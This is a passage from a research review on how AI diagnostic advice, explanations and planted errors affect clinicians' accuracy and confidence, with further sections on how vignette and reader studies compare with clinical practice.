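Some studies that report a benefit from explanations cannot show whether explanations protect clinicians against errors in the advice. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept any advice, right or wrong, would also improve their accuracy.

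### Does written reasoning work better?

A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in an experiment with 101 US radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, which consisted of a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

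In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's diagnosis or, for the list, its first choice. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control, in points | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **Five ranked diagnoses** | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
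| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who saw the reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with reasoning and 25% to 31% without it, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with reasoning. If that increase is real, the reasoning seems to have led radiologists to accept more right diagnoses without making them worse at rejecting wrong ones, which would still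 be useful.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it had to reason step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra right answer could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to about 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94% of the time with reasoning and 96% with the list. This analysis excludes the cases in which the formats differed most, so it can't rule out a benefit.

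The result for the list is surprising because a differential diagnosis is meant to help clinicians consider alternatives. GPT-4's first choice was correct in 13 cases and its second in another three, while its third, fourth and fifth choices were never correct. When the first choice was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so readers stop looking for other possibilities. That may be true, but it would not explain why radiologists overlooked the second choice when it was correct.

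GPT-4's accuracy also differed between formats. It was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with a diagnosis alone and four with reasoning, and the wrong answers in those seven cases may have been more believable. The researchers did not record what each radiologist thought before seeing the advice, so those who agreed with a wrong diagnosis may not have had the right one beforehand. An experiment that showed every group the same diagnosis, right or wrong, and varied only the explanation would avoid differences in both how often GPT-4 was wrong and which errors it made.

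Other recent studies suggest that persuasive text can increase both corrections and losses. In the melanoma task by Xu and colleagues, laypeople gained more from right predictions and lost more from wrong ones when they saw a written explanation. The physicians in Chanda's study rarely resisted a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its diagnosis. A physician can therefore check every step and still miss the reason for an error.

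An independent assessment of a model's advice may be more useful than a longer argument from the same model. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a display that included traffic-light ratings based on three other models improved physicians' scores. Unlike an explanation written to support a recommendation, such a rating can signal that the recommendation may be wrong. Its usefulness depends on the other models not making the same mistake, which is easier to ensure when researchers plant the errors than when the errors are ones that language models share.

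## What does advice do to clinicians' confidence?

Advice tends to make people more confident in their diagnoses, even when the advice is wrong. Most of the evidence for this comes from medical students rather than practising clinicians. Even without advice, clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, so they may not look for help with the cases where they most need it.

Confidence matters because a clinician who is often sure and wrong will keep diagnoses she should give up, even when an adviser disagrees. Advice can also change her confidence without changing her diagnosis. Suppose a physician wrongly diagnoses myeloma in the invented endocarditis case, and the program also suggests myeloma. The case counts as "still missed", just as it would have without the program, but she may now be too sure to order the blood cultures that would reveal the infection.

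### How do researchers measure calibration?

Researchers usually ask clinicians how sure they are of each diagnosis and compare their answers with how often they are right. A physician who says she is 80% sure of each of 50 diagnoses should get 40 of them right. If she gets only 30 right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she gets 45 right, she is underconfident by 10.

A clinician can be well calibrated on average even if she is no more confident in her right diagnoses than in her wrong ones. If she is right in 60% of cases and reports 60% confidence in every case, her average confidence matches her accuracy, but she can't use her confidence to decide which cases to check. Researchers therefore also compare confidence in right diagnoses with confidence in wrong ones.

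Ratings are hard to interpret because a physician who gives herself 6 out of 10 may mean "fairly sure" rather than "60% likely". Exaggerating also costs her nothing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, dealt with both problems by asking for probabilities and paying participants according to a quadratic scoring rule. For each set of probabilities, the payment in yuan was:

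payment = 2 − the sum, over all options, of (probability given to the option − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a physician is 70% sure that a patient has endocarditis and thinks lymphoma is the only other possibility. The last column shows how much she can expect to earn, given her beliefs.

| Probability she reports for endocarditis | Payment if it is endocarditis | Payment if it is lymphoma | Average payment |
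|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **70% (her real belief)** | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |

She earns the most on average by reporting her real belief. With two options, if *b* is her real belief and *r* is what she reports, her average payment is 2 − 2*b*(1 − *b*) − 2(*r* − *b*)². Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *b* and lowers her payment more the further *r* is from *b*. A simpler rule that paid her the probability she gave to the correct option would not work, because she would earn 0.70 on average by claiming to be certain and only 0.58 by being honest. The quadratic rule's incentive is small, though, since claiming to be certain costs this physician only 0.18 yuan on average, or about 2.5 US cents.

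Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by summing the squares of the probabilities a physician gave to the possible diagnoses. With five options, the score ranges from 0.2 for someone who considers them equally likely to 1 for someone who is certain. The physician in the example, who gave 70% to one diagnosis and 30% to another, scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If she is well calibrated, the first diagnosis will be correct in seven out of ten such cases and the second in the other three. She will then have given the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, equal to her score. An average score higher than the average probability given to correct diagnoses is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

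### Do clinicians know when they are right?

The 216 physicians and students who tested QMR and Iliad also rated, before using the program, how likely they would be to seek help with each case. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) treated a low likelihood of seeking help as confidence and compared it with whether the participant had listed the correct diagnosis. They measured agreement between the two with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 overall, 0.35 among students, 0.29 among faculty and 0.23 among residents.

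When confidence and correctness did not match, residents were overconfident 41% of the time, faculty 36% and students 25%. Most mismatches were therefore underconfidence. The scoring may have contributed to this, because a physician who listed endocarditis fourth, without much faith in it, would count as right but unsure.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that participants were confident but wrong in 17% of all cases. Their first lists missed the correct diagnosis in about 60% of cases, so they were confident in more than a quarter of the cases they got wrong.

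A 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues found much worse calibration. According to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), they asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder vignettes and rate their confidence in each diagnosis. About half of the physicians got the easier cases right, but only 6% did so for the most difficult ones, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Some Physicians Are Overconfident about Their Diagnostic Accuracy*. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. However physicians interpret the scale, their confidence should fall by more than 0.8 points when their accuracy falls by over 40 percentage points.

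The hard cases may have been unusually misleading. The researchers told CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, that one involved a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and painful shoulders. When almost everyone misses a diagnosis, the patient often looks like a typical example of something else, so physicians have good reason to feel sure. With only two hard vignettes, the study cannot show how overconfident physicians are on difficult cases in general.

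Specialists were overconfident too in a study of rheumatology vignettes, *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*. Rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it was not. Those figures imply an overall average of about 58%, but the correct diagnosis was among their top three only 42% of the time.

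Confidence is also a poor indicator of which clinicians diagnose most accurately. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence between internal medicine residents accounted for only 3% of the variation in their accuracy. But the residents had some awareness of their mistakes. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and said they had put more effort into the cases they got wrong.

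### Do they ask for help when they need it?

A clinician who wrongly believes she has the answer has little reason to consult a program. Friedman asked participants whether they would seek help, and they often said yes when they already had the correct diagnosis and no when they had missed it.

In Meyer's study, more confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. Physicians did request more reference materials for the harder cases, so Hardeep Singh, a co-author, slightly overstated the result when he told CRICO that they did not seek help when they most needed it. The residents in the study of diagnostic time wanted to consult extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. If residents could open a diagnostic program only when they wanted help, they would not use it in about a third of the cases they got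 wrong.

Meyer suggested to CRICO that part of the problem is a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but a physician may send a patient home and never learn what the illness was.

These results support using software that offers advice without being asked, because it would reach clinicians who are confident but wrong. It would also reach clinicians who are confident and right, and wrong advice can only harm them. Most vignette experiments likewise show participants advice on every case, whether they want it or not. They may therefore overstate how often a tool that clinicians must choose to open would lead them both to correct wrong diagnoses and to abandon right ones.

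### Students and GPT-4o

Khanna and colleagues recorded the confidence of 257 Chinese medical students, in their fourth to sixth years, before and after advice. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The paper calls these diagnostic decisions, but the students chose a medication from five options rather than naming a disease.

For each case, the students divided 100% between the options and predicted how confident they would be after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They then saw the advice and divided the 100% again. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. The students had been right on about 62% of questions in an earlier unaided test.

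Even when GPT-4o was wrong, explanations raised students' confidence from 0.840 to 0.886, measured as the sum of the squared probabilities they gave each option. These students were close to certain, since putting 91% on one option and 9% on another scores 0.84, and a 94% and 6% split scores about 0.89. After wrong advice, they gave the correct option an average probability of 14% without an explanation and 9% with one. Explanations did improve their answers when GPT-4o was right.

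A clinician can be right to become more confident in an answer that turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example, she is 70% sure of a diagnosis and her adviser is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, she should become 90% sure, and in one of every ten such cases both will be wrong. Her confidence would be calibrated over all her cases, but researchers who looked only at her wrong answers would see false confidence.

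The students were overconfident. Across all cases, those who saw explanations gave the correct option an average probability of 71%, and those who saw none gave it 68%. If they were at least as confident when GPT-4o was right as when it was wrong, their average confidence was at least 89% with explanations and 84% without, so both groups were overconfident by at least 16 points. Explanations raised accuracy as well as confidence, so it is less clear that the explanations made calibration much worse.

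The students also expected too much of the advice before they saw it. On average, they predicted that it would close more than three-quarters of the gap between their confidence and complete certainty. A student who had no idea of the answer but knew that the adviser was right 73% of the time should have expected the advice to close about 44% of the gap.

To measure trust after the advice, the researchers calculated how accurate a student would have to believe GPT-4o was to justify the change in her probabilities. For example, a student who gives an option 30% should raise it to about 82% if an adviser with 73% accuracy recommends it. If she raises it to 85%, she is treating the adviser as about 77% accurate. (The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors fall evenly on the other four options.)

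| Accuracy implied by students' changes | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **When GPT-4o was right** | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| **When GPT-4o was wrong** | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The 88.2% that Khanna and colleagues emphasise is 15 points above GPT-4o's real accuracy, but it comes from cases in which GPT-4o was right. A student who sees the correct medication recommended may remember why it is correct, which justifies more confidence than GPT-4o's accuracy alone would. The cases in which GPT-4o was wrong are a better test of excessive trust. In those cases, students who saw no explanation trusted it only about 3 points too much, and those who saw one about 6 points too much.

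Explanations had a larger effect on students who had started with the right answer. After wrong advice, these students took away most of the probability they had placed on that answer, leaving an average of 36% if they saw no explanation and 21% if they saw one.

Showing students GPT-4o's uncertainty did not stop them from trusting it too much when it was wrong. Some students saw its advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Without an explanation, seeing probabilities lowered their trust. When GPT-4o was wrong, they treated it as 72% accurate, compared with 80% among students who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation, the figures were 80% and 79%, so the explanation seems to have removed the benefit of showing uncertainty. However, the evidence that explanations affected the two formats differently is weak, and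 the apparent difference could be due to chance.

### When the explanation is deliberately misleading

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested students with less training and used deliberate errors. They randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations to three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI-generated explanations, and one received misleading explanations that often drew a false conclusion from accurate facts. Solan (2026) gives the main results in *Study*, a news report on the trial.

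| Explanations | Correct answers | Average confidence (3-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 21% | 1.42 |
| **Correct** | 23% | 1.90 |
| **Misleading** | 9% | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' confidence by about half a point. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer helped them find their mistakes.

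The misleading explanations influenced the answers. Of the wrong answers in that group, 70% were the option the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. For the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation.

The questions were far too hard for these students. If each had five options, as many licensing questions do, students without explanations did about as well as if they had guessed. Misleading explanations therefore could not lower accuracy much, and the students had little knowledge with which to judge an explanation. The misleading group gave only about 83 right answers out of 925, which is a small number for detecting a difference in confidence. Correct explanations improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which is odd because most people in other experiments did much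 better with correct advice. The correct explanations may have indicated an answer less clearly than the misleading ones did.

In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, explanations written by a language model increased laypeople's confidence too, even when the model was wrong, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

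### Practising clinicians

Experienced clinicians may not respond like these students, because they know more about the cases and may have a firmer first opinion. But the studies that measured experienced clinicians' confidence are small, and none of them paid participants for reporting their probabilities honestly.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who read mammograms with an AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their BI-RADS category in 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell, so the AI's most common effect may have been to reassure residents about an answer they had already given. However, a second look may itself raise confidence, and no group reread the images without the AI.

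In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' average confidence was 1.33 with an AI and 1.09 without one. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not reflect that difference. As with the students, having advice seems to have reassured them whether or not it was good.

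If clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad by how confident they feel, asking them to judge the advice explicitly might help. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this with 20 physicians in Japan in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. The physicians read 20 cases based on real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet before they see a doctor. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten randomly chosen physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

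| Physician's judgement | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **"It is on the list"** | 87 | 64 |
| **"It is not on the list"** | 13 | 36 |

The clinicians correctly judged whether a list contained the right diagnosis in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%), not much better than the 50% they would have got by always saying yes. They noticed only about a third of the lists that lacked the correct diagnosis. Their doubts were rare but worth taking seriously, since they were right 73% of the time when they rejected a list.

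Judging the AI's lists did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who judged each list were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards, those who had judged the lists estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. Its actual accuracy was 50%, so judging the lists may have made physicians trust the AI too much, although the difference between the two groups' estimates could also be due to chance.

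Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly, and only 20.8% when they had misjudged it. This gap doesn't show that judging the AI better would improve diagnoses, because a physician who already knows that the patient has appendicitis can check whether it is on the list, while one who doesn't know has to guess. The question gave physicians no new information about the patient or the program. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest adding information such as the program's reasoning or a second AI's assessment of when to rely on the first. Their trial had ten physicians per group and was designed to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

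## How do vignette experiments differ from clinical work?

Vignette experiments probably exaggerate how often advice improves or worsens a diagnosis. Participants see advice on every case, many cases are unusually hard, and nobody catches a mistake later. Experiments with planted errors exaggerate the loss of accuracy most, because a real tool would usually be wrong less often. But some differences may make clinicians look more careful than they are in practice. Researchers have tested few of these effects directly.

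### What changes when the patient is on paper

The vignette in the invented endocarditis case mentions a faint murmur, but with a real patient, someone would first have to hear it. A physician who missed it could not enter it into the program, so both would probably get the diagnosis wrong, and the advice could neither correct nor mislead her. Because vignettes present findings that are already selected and written up, clinicians and tools are less likely to share such mistakes, so advice has more chances both to help and to harm.

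A written case also omits things a clinician would notice, such as how ill the man looks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists performed better when they had contextual information about the patient. In practice, clinicians often know things that the tool does not, which gives them more reason to reject a wrong suggestion. Their retention rate may therefore be higher with patients than with written cases.

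A vignette experiment ends when the clinician gives a diagnosis, but in clinical work that diagnosis can still be revised. A physician who wrongly drops endocarditis can listen to the heart again, a colleague may question her diagnosis, or a blood test may come back positive. Counting every negative consultation as a lasting loss therefore overstates the harm. Counting every corrected diagnosis as a lasting gain likewise overstates the benefit, because the same checks would have caught some of those errors without the advice.

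Because vignettes have no consequences for patients, the experiments could overestimate or underestimate the effect of suggestions in clinical work. *Variation in severe postpartum hemorrhage management*, a vignette study of obstetricians, notes that a vignette cannot create the urgency and stress of treating a woman who is bleeding after childbirth. With no patient at risk, a clinician may accept a suggestion she would check in practice. But she also has no other patients waiting, which makes checking easier.

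Clinicians who know researchers are watching may try harder or give the textbook answer. According to the obstetric study, this can make vignettes overstate how well clinicians follow guidelines. If participants also check advice more carefully than usual, or suspect some of it is deliberately wrong, experiments will overstate the retention rate.

Hard cases exaggerate corrections because clinicians start with more wrong answers. The study by Ramnarayan and colleagues included easy cases, but it still showed Isabel's suggestions to every participant and did not let anyone skip a step. Making people read advice exaggerates both corrections and losses, because they may ignore a tool when using it is optional. In a laboratory search task in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), few participants used computer aid when they could choose whether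 to have it.

Wrong advice is also much more common in many experiments than in normal use. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI in the eye-tracking study of mammograms missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, an error rate of 47%. For comparison, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* cites a review in which AI systems missed 13% of abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 11% of normal ones.

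### Do doctors treat vignettes as they treat patients?

The best-known evidence on how vignettes compare with clinical work comes from *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). Peabody and colleagues sent trained actors, called standardised patients, to clinics at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The actors arrived unannounced and presented eight cases of common conditions to 20 physicians, who also answered vignettes that matched those cases. The researchers measured the share of recommended steps that physicians took, such as asking the right questions and choosing the right treatment.

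Physicians scored 76.2% with the actors and 71.0% on the vignettes. Their score based on the medical records of the actors' visits was only 65.6%, presumably because physicians do not write down everything they do. A later study at four sites found almost the same pattern, with scores of 73%, 68% and 63% (UCSF, 2004).

These results support using vignettes to measure the average quality of a group's care. They are less informative about experiments that test diagnostic suggestions, because the physicians received none. The cases were also routine, and *Surveys in clinical research*, a 2026 methods paper, cautions that most evidence for the validity of vignettes comes from low-risk conditions.

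In rural China, however, doctors did much better on a vignette than in practice. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent actors who reported a persistent cough and fever to village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals. Doctors managed only 41% of the 274 visits correctly, even though the researchers counted any referral, chest X-ray or sputum test as correct. When doctors later faced the same case as a vignette, the rate of correct management was 45 percentage points higher, and they prescribed antibiotics much less often.

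The gap was even larger in Delhi. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that doctors there ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than for actors. Researchers call this the "know-do gap", the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do.

Clinicians do not always perform better in vignettes than with real patients. In *What do health workers in Timor-Leste want, know and do?*, general practitioners scored higher in vignettes than with real patients for taking a history (65% against 54%), but lower for choosing a treatment (59% against 74%). The vignettes may have described harder cases than those the researchers observed in practice.

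The American and Chinese results could differ because doctors in the two countries work under different conditions. In the Chinese vignettes, interviewers told doctors that the patient would answer any question and follow any instruction, so a doctor could order an X-ray without persuading anyone to travel or pay for it. Vignettes may predict practice well only where doctors can easily order the right test.

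This matters for diagnostic advice because a program mainly supplies ideas. If a doctor knows that a long cough and fever suggest tuberculosis but doesn't ask patients how long they have been coughing, a timely suggestion might prompt him to ask. A vignette could miss this benefit because he would ask anyway in the vignette. If he does ask patients but can't easily order the test, the suggestion may change nothing in practice, and a vignette could overstate its benefit.

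### Which habits carry over?

Some habits seem to carry over from vignettes to practice better than others. Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, asked 252 English GPs whether they would urgently refer each of 48 hypothetical patients who might have bowel cancer. They separated each GP's ability to tell which patients needed urgent referral from the GP's general willingness to refer.

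One study compared GPs' willingness to refer vignette patients, and their ability to distinguish between those patients, with the record of the practice where each GP worked. GPs were less willing to refer vignette patients if a larger share of their practice's real urgent referrals turned out to be cancer. This makes sense, since a practice that refers only the clearest cases will refer fewer patients who don't have cancer. The GPs' ability to distinguish between patients was not detectably related to their practice's record.

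Willingness was also more stable than ability. Among 165 GPs who had completed a similar study of lung cancer, willingness to refer correlated at 0.39 between the two studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ability correlated at 0.01. By analogy, a clinician's general readiness to follow advice might carry over to practice better than her ability to tell good advice from bad. This is only a guess, because this study involved no advice and its records described whole practices rather than individual GPs.

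### Mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

Radiology allows a closer comparison, because researchers can show radiologists the same images they once read for real patients. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, where they also differed less from one another.

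Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Ten expert readers in Australia reread up to 200 of their own clinical cases under test conditions. Agreement between the clinical and test readings was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When another group read one set of cases twice under identical test conditions, agreement was 0.77, so ordinary inconsistency between readings explained much of the disagreement.

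Readers in the Australian study tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, but the selection of cases could explain this. For each reader, the researchers aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had missed in the clinic and ten that the reader had found. Oversampling the misses lowered the clinical detection rate for these cases, so readers were likely to do better in the test even if the laboratory setting made no difference.

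An individual clinician's test score is a poor guide to their clinical work. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 US radiologists' test results with their clinical records. On tests with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, radiologists who found more cancers also tended to find more in practice (a correlation of 0.46), but on tests with 30 cancers the correlation was close to zero.

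Radiologists in that study found an average of 69% of the abnormalities on the test and 87% of cancers in the clinic. But the test included harder images, and some of its abnormalities were not cancer. When the same mammograms were compared, radiologists found about the same share of cancers in the test as in the original clinical readings, most of which other radiologists had done. The 18-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how the laboratory affects performance.

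### When disease is common

Reader studies usually have a much higher rate of disease than screening does, because otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of normal images. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images has good reason to treat a doubtful shadow as suspicious. The same shadow is more likely to be harmless in screening, where almost every woman is healthy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in routine screening and in a laboratory. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with fictitious names to a US hospital's normal screening work. Half of these showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms read in that period showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

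| | Normal screening work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of mammograms with cancer** | About 1% | 50% |
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy women wrongly recalled** | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work, including seven that all six laboratory readers found. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they believe a real patient is involved.

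Earlier evidence was limited and mixed. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, checked 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that varied how common disease was. In one, radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs found 60% of the clots when 20% of patients had them, and 75% when 60% of patients did. The other two found no significant effect on accuracy, but disease was present in at most 28% of their cases, a much lower proportion than in many reader studies.

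If expectations matter this much, they should also affect how radiologists respond to wrong advice. An AI's "no cancer" is easy to doubt in a laboratory study where half the women have cancer, but in screening it agrees with what the radiologist already expects. Laboratory studies may underestimate how often radiologists in screening will accept a false all-clear and overestimate how often they will accept a false alarm. This is still a prediction, because none of these studies varied both the advice and the frequency of disease.

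### From the laboratory to 1,000 patients

We can estimate what wrong advice might do in a clinic by keeping a retention rate from an experiment, replacing the experiment's error rate with a more realistic one, and applying the earlier formulas for gains and losses.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that 5.08% of US outpatients experience a diagnostic error. Suppose, then, that doctors' initial diagnoses are right for 949 of 1,000 patients and wrong for 51. Suppose also that they respond to advice as Chanda's physicians did, keeping 64.6% of their correct diagnoses when the advice is wrong and adopting 64.3% of correct suggestions when their own diagnosis is wrong. The table compares a tool that is seldom wrong when the doctor is right with one that is wrong more often in those cases. For the 51 patients the doctors misdiagnose, both tools give the correct diagnosis 79.5% of the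 time, as CORA did.

| Per 1,000 patients | Advice wrong for 2% of patients whose doctor is right | Advice wrong for 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right, advice wrong** | 19 | 95 |
| **Correct diagnoses lost** | 7 | 34 |
| **Wrong diagnoses corrected** | 26 | 26 |
| **Net change in correct diagnoses** | +19 | −8 |

The 2% is a guess at how a strong model would do on routine cases. The 10% is close to CORA's 9.2% in Chanda's study. If the advice were wrong half the time, as it was for one group in the Pakistani trial, the same doctors would lose 168 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

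The benefit disappears when the advice is wrong for about 8% of the patients whose doctor is right. CORA raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points in the experiment, but a tool that was wrong as often would do slightly more harm than good in this clinic, because the doctors make so few mistakes for it to correct. Uncertainty in the retention rate alone puts the number of lost diagnoses between 4 and 9 in the first column and between 21 and 47 in the second. The estimated rate may also be too low for real patients, because it comes from multiple-choice questions.

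The numbers are much smaller in breast screening because cancer is rare. In the eye-tracking study, readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, instead of 71%, or about 45% fewer. The AI missed cancers in 14 of the 60 mammograms, so this drop equals roughly 75 additional missed cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the test.

In a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists reading without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. If an AI missed 13% of those, the rate cited for chest X-rays, and radiologists again lost 45% of the cancers it missed, they would lose about 0.3 per 1,000 women, or one for every 3,400 women screened. Each wrong all-clear has the same effect in both calculations, but radiologists lose about 250 times as many cancers in the test. Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, so the other reader might catch some of these cancers.

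### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that doctors read the advice for every patient. If they opened the tool for a random tenth of patients, both the losses and the corrections would fall by 90%. In practice, they would probably open it when they felt unsure, so more correct diagnoses than mistakes would go without advice. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so they would also miss some advice they needed.

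It also assumes that doctors resist wrong advice equally well however rare it is. In one experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A retention rate from an experiment where the advice is often wrong may therefore be too high for a tool that is almost always right.

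Even if doctors followed every wrong suggestion at the 2% error rate, they would lose only 19 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, compared with 34 at the 10% rate. But the losses at the 2% rate would be harder to prevent, because few doctors would see enough errors to learn to recognize them.

Finally, losing a correct diagnosis does not always harm the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites estimates that outpatient diagnostic errors affect about 12 million US adults a year, and that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people. These estimates come from different studies and cover different errors, so we can't reliably calculate a rate of harm from them, but they suggest that most errors do not cause death or permanent disability. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of these serious harms, so the effect of advice on patients depends heavily on which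 diagnoses doctors gain and lose.

### Why researchers still need vignettes

Vignettes let researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice without putting a patient at risk. *Creating and administering video vignettes* makes a similar case for research on how doctors communicate uncertainty, where vignettes let researchers vary what a doctor says without harming real patients. The case is stronger for diagnostic advice, because no ethics committee should let researchers tell a doctor that a real patient with endocarditis probably has myeloma.

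Researchers would need a long time to observe enough of a tool's own mistakes in clinical work. To observe 50 cases in which the doctor was right and the advice wrong, they would need about 2,600 patients at the 2% error rate above, or about 77,000 women in the screening example. They would also have to record each doctor's opinion before the advice appeared and establish the correct diagnosis for every patient. If they noticed a dangerous suggestion while the patient was still in care, they would have to warn the doctor, which would end the observation.

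Evans and colleagues' method could make such experiments more realistic. Researchers could attach wrong AI readings to mammograms with fictitious names and add them to radiologists' normal work. Evans's team revealed that a case was not genuine only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, and none of the radiologists said they had recognised one earlier. The method is slow, because each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases in nine months. But radiologists would respond to the wrong advice as they do in practice, and no patient would be waiting for the result.

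## What happened when such tools were tried with patients?

When researchers tried these tools in clinics, clinicians' diagnoses improved modestly or showed no detectable improvement, and no trial described here found that patients did better. Most of the studies measured only the average effect. Two compared clinicians' decisions before and after advice, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often clinicians abandon correct diagnoses.

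### Actors in the consulting room

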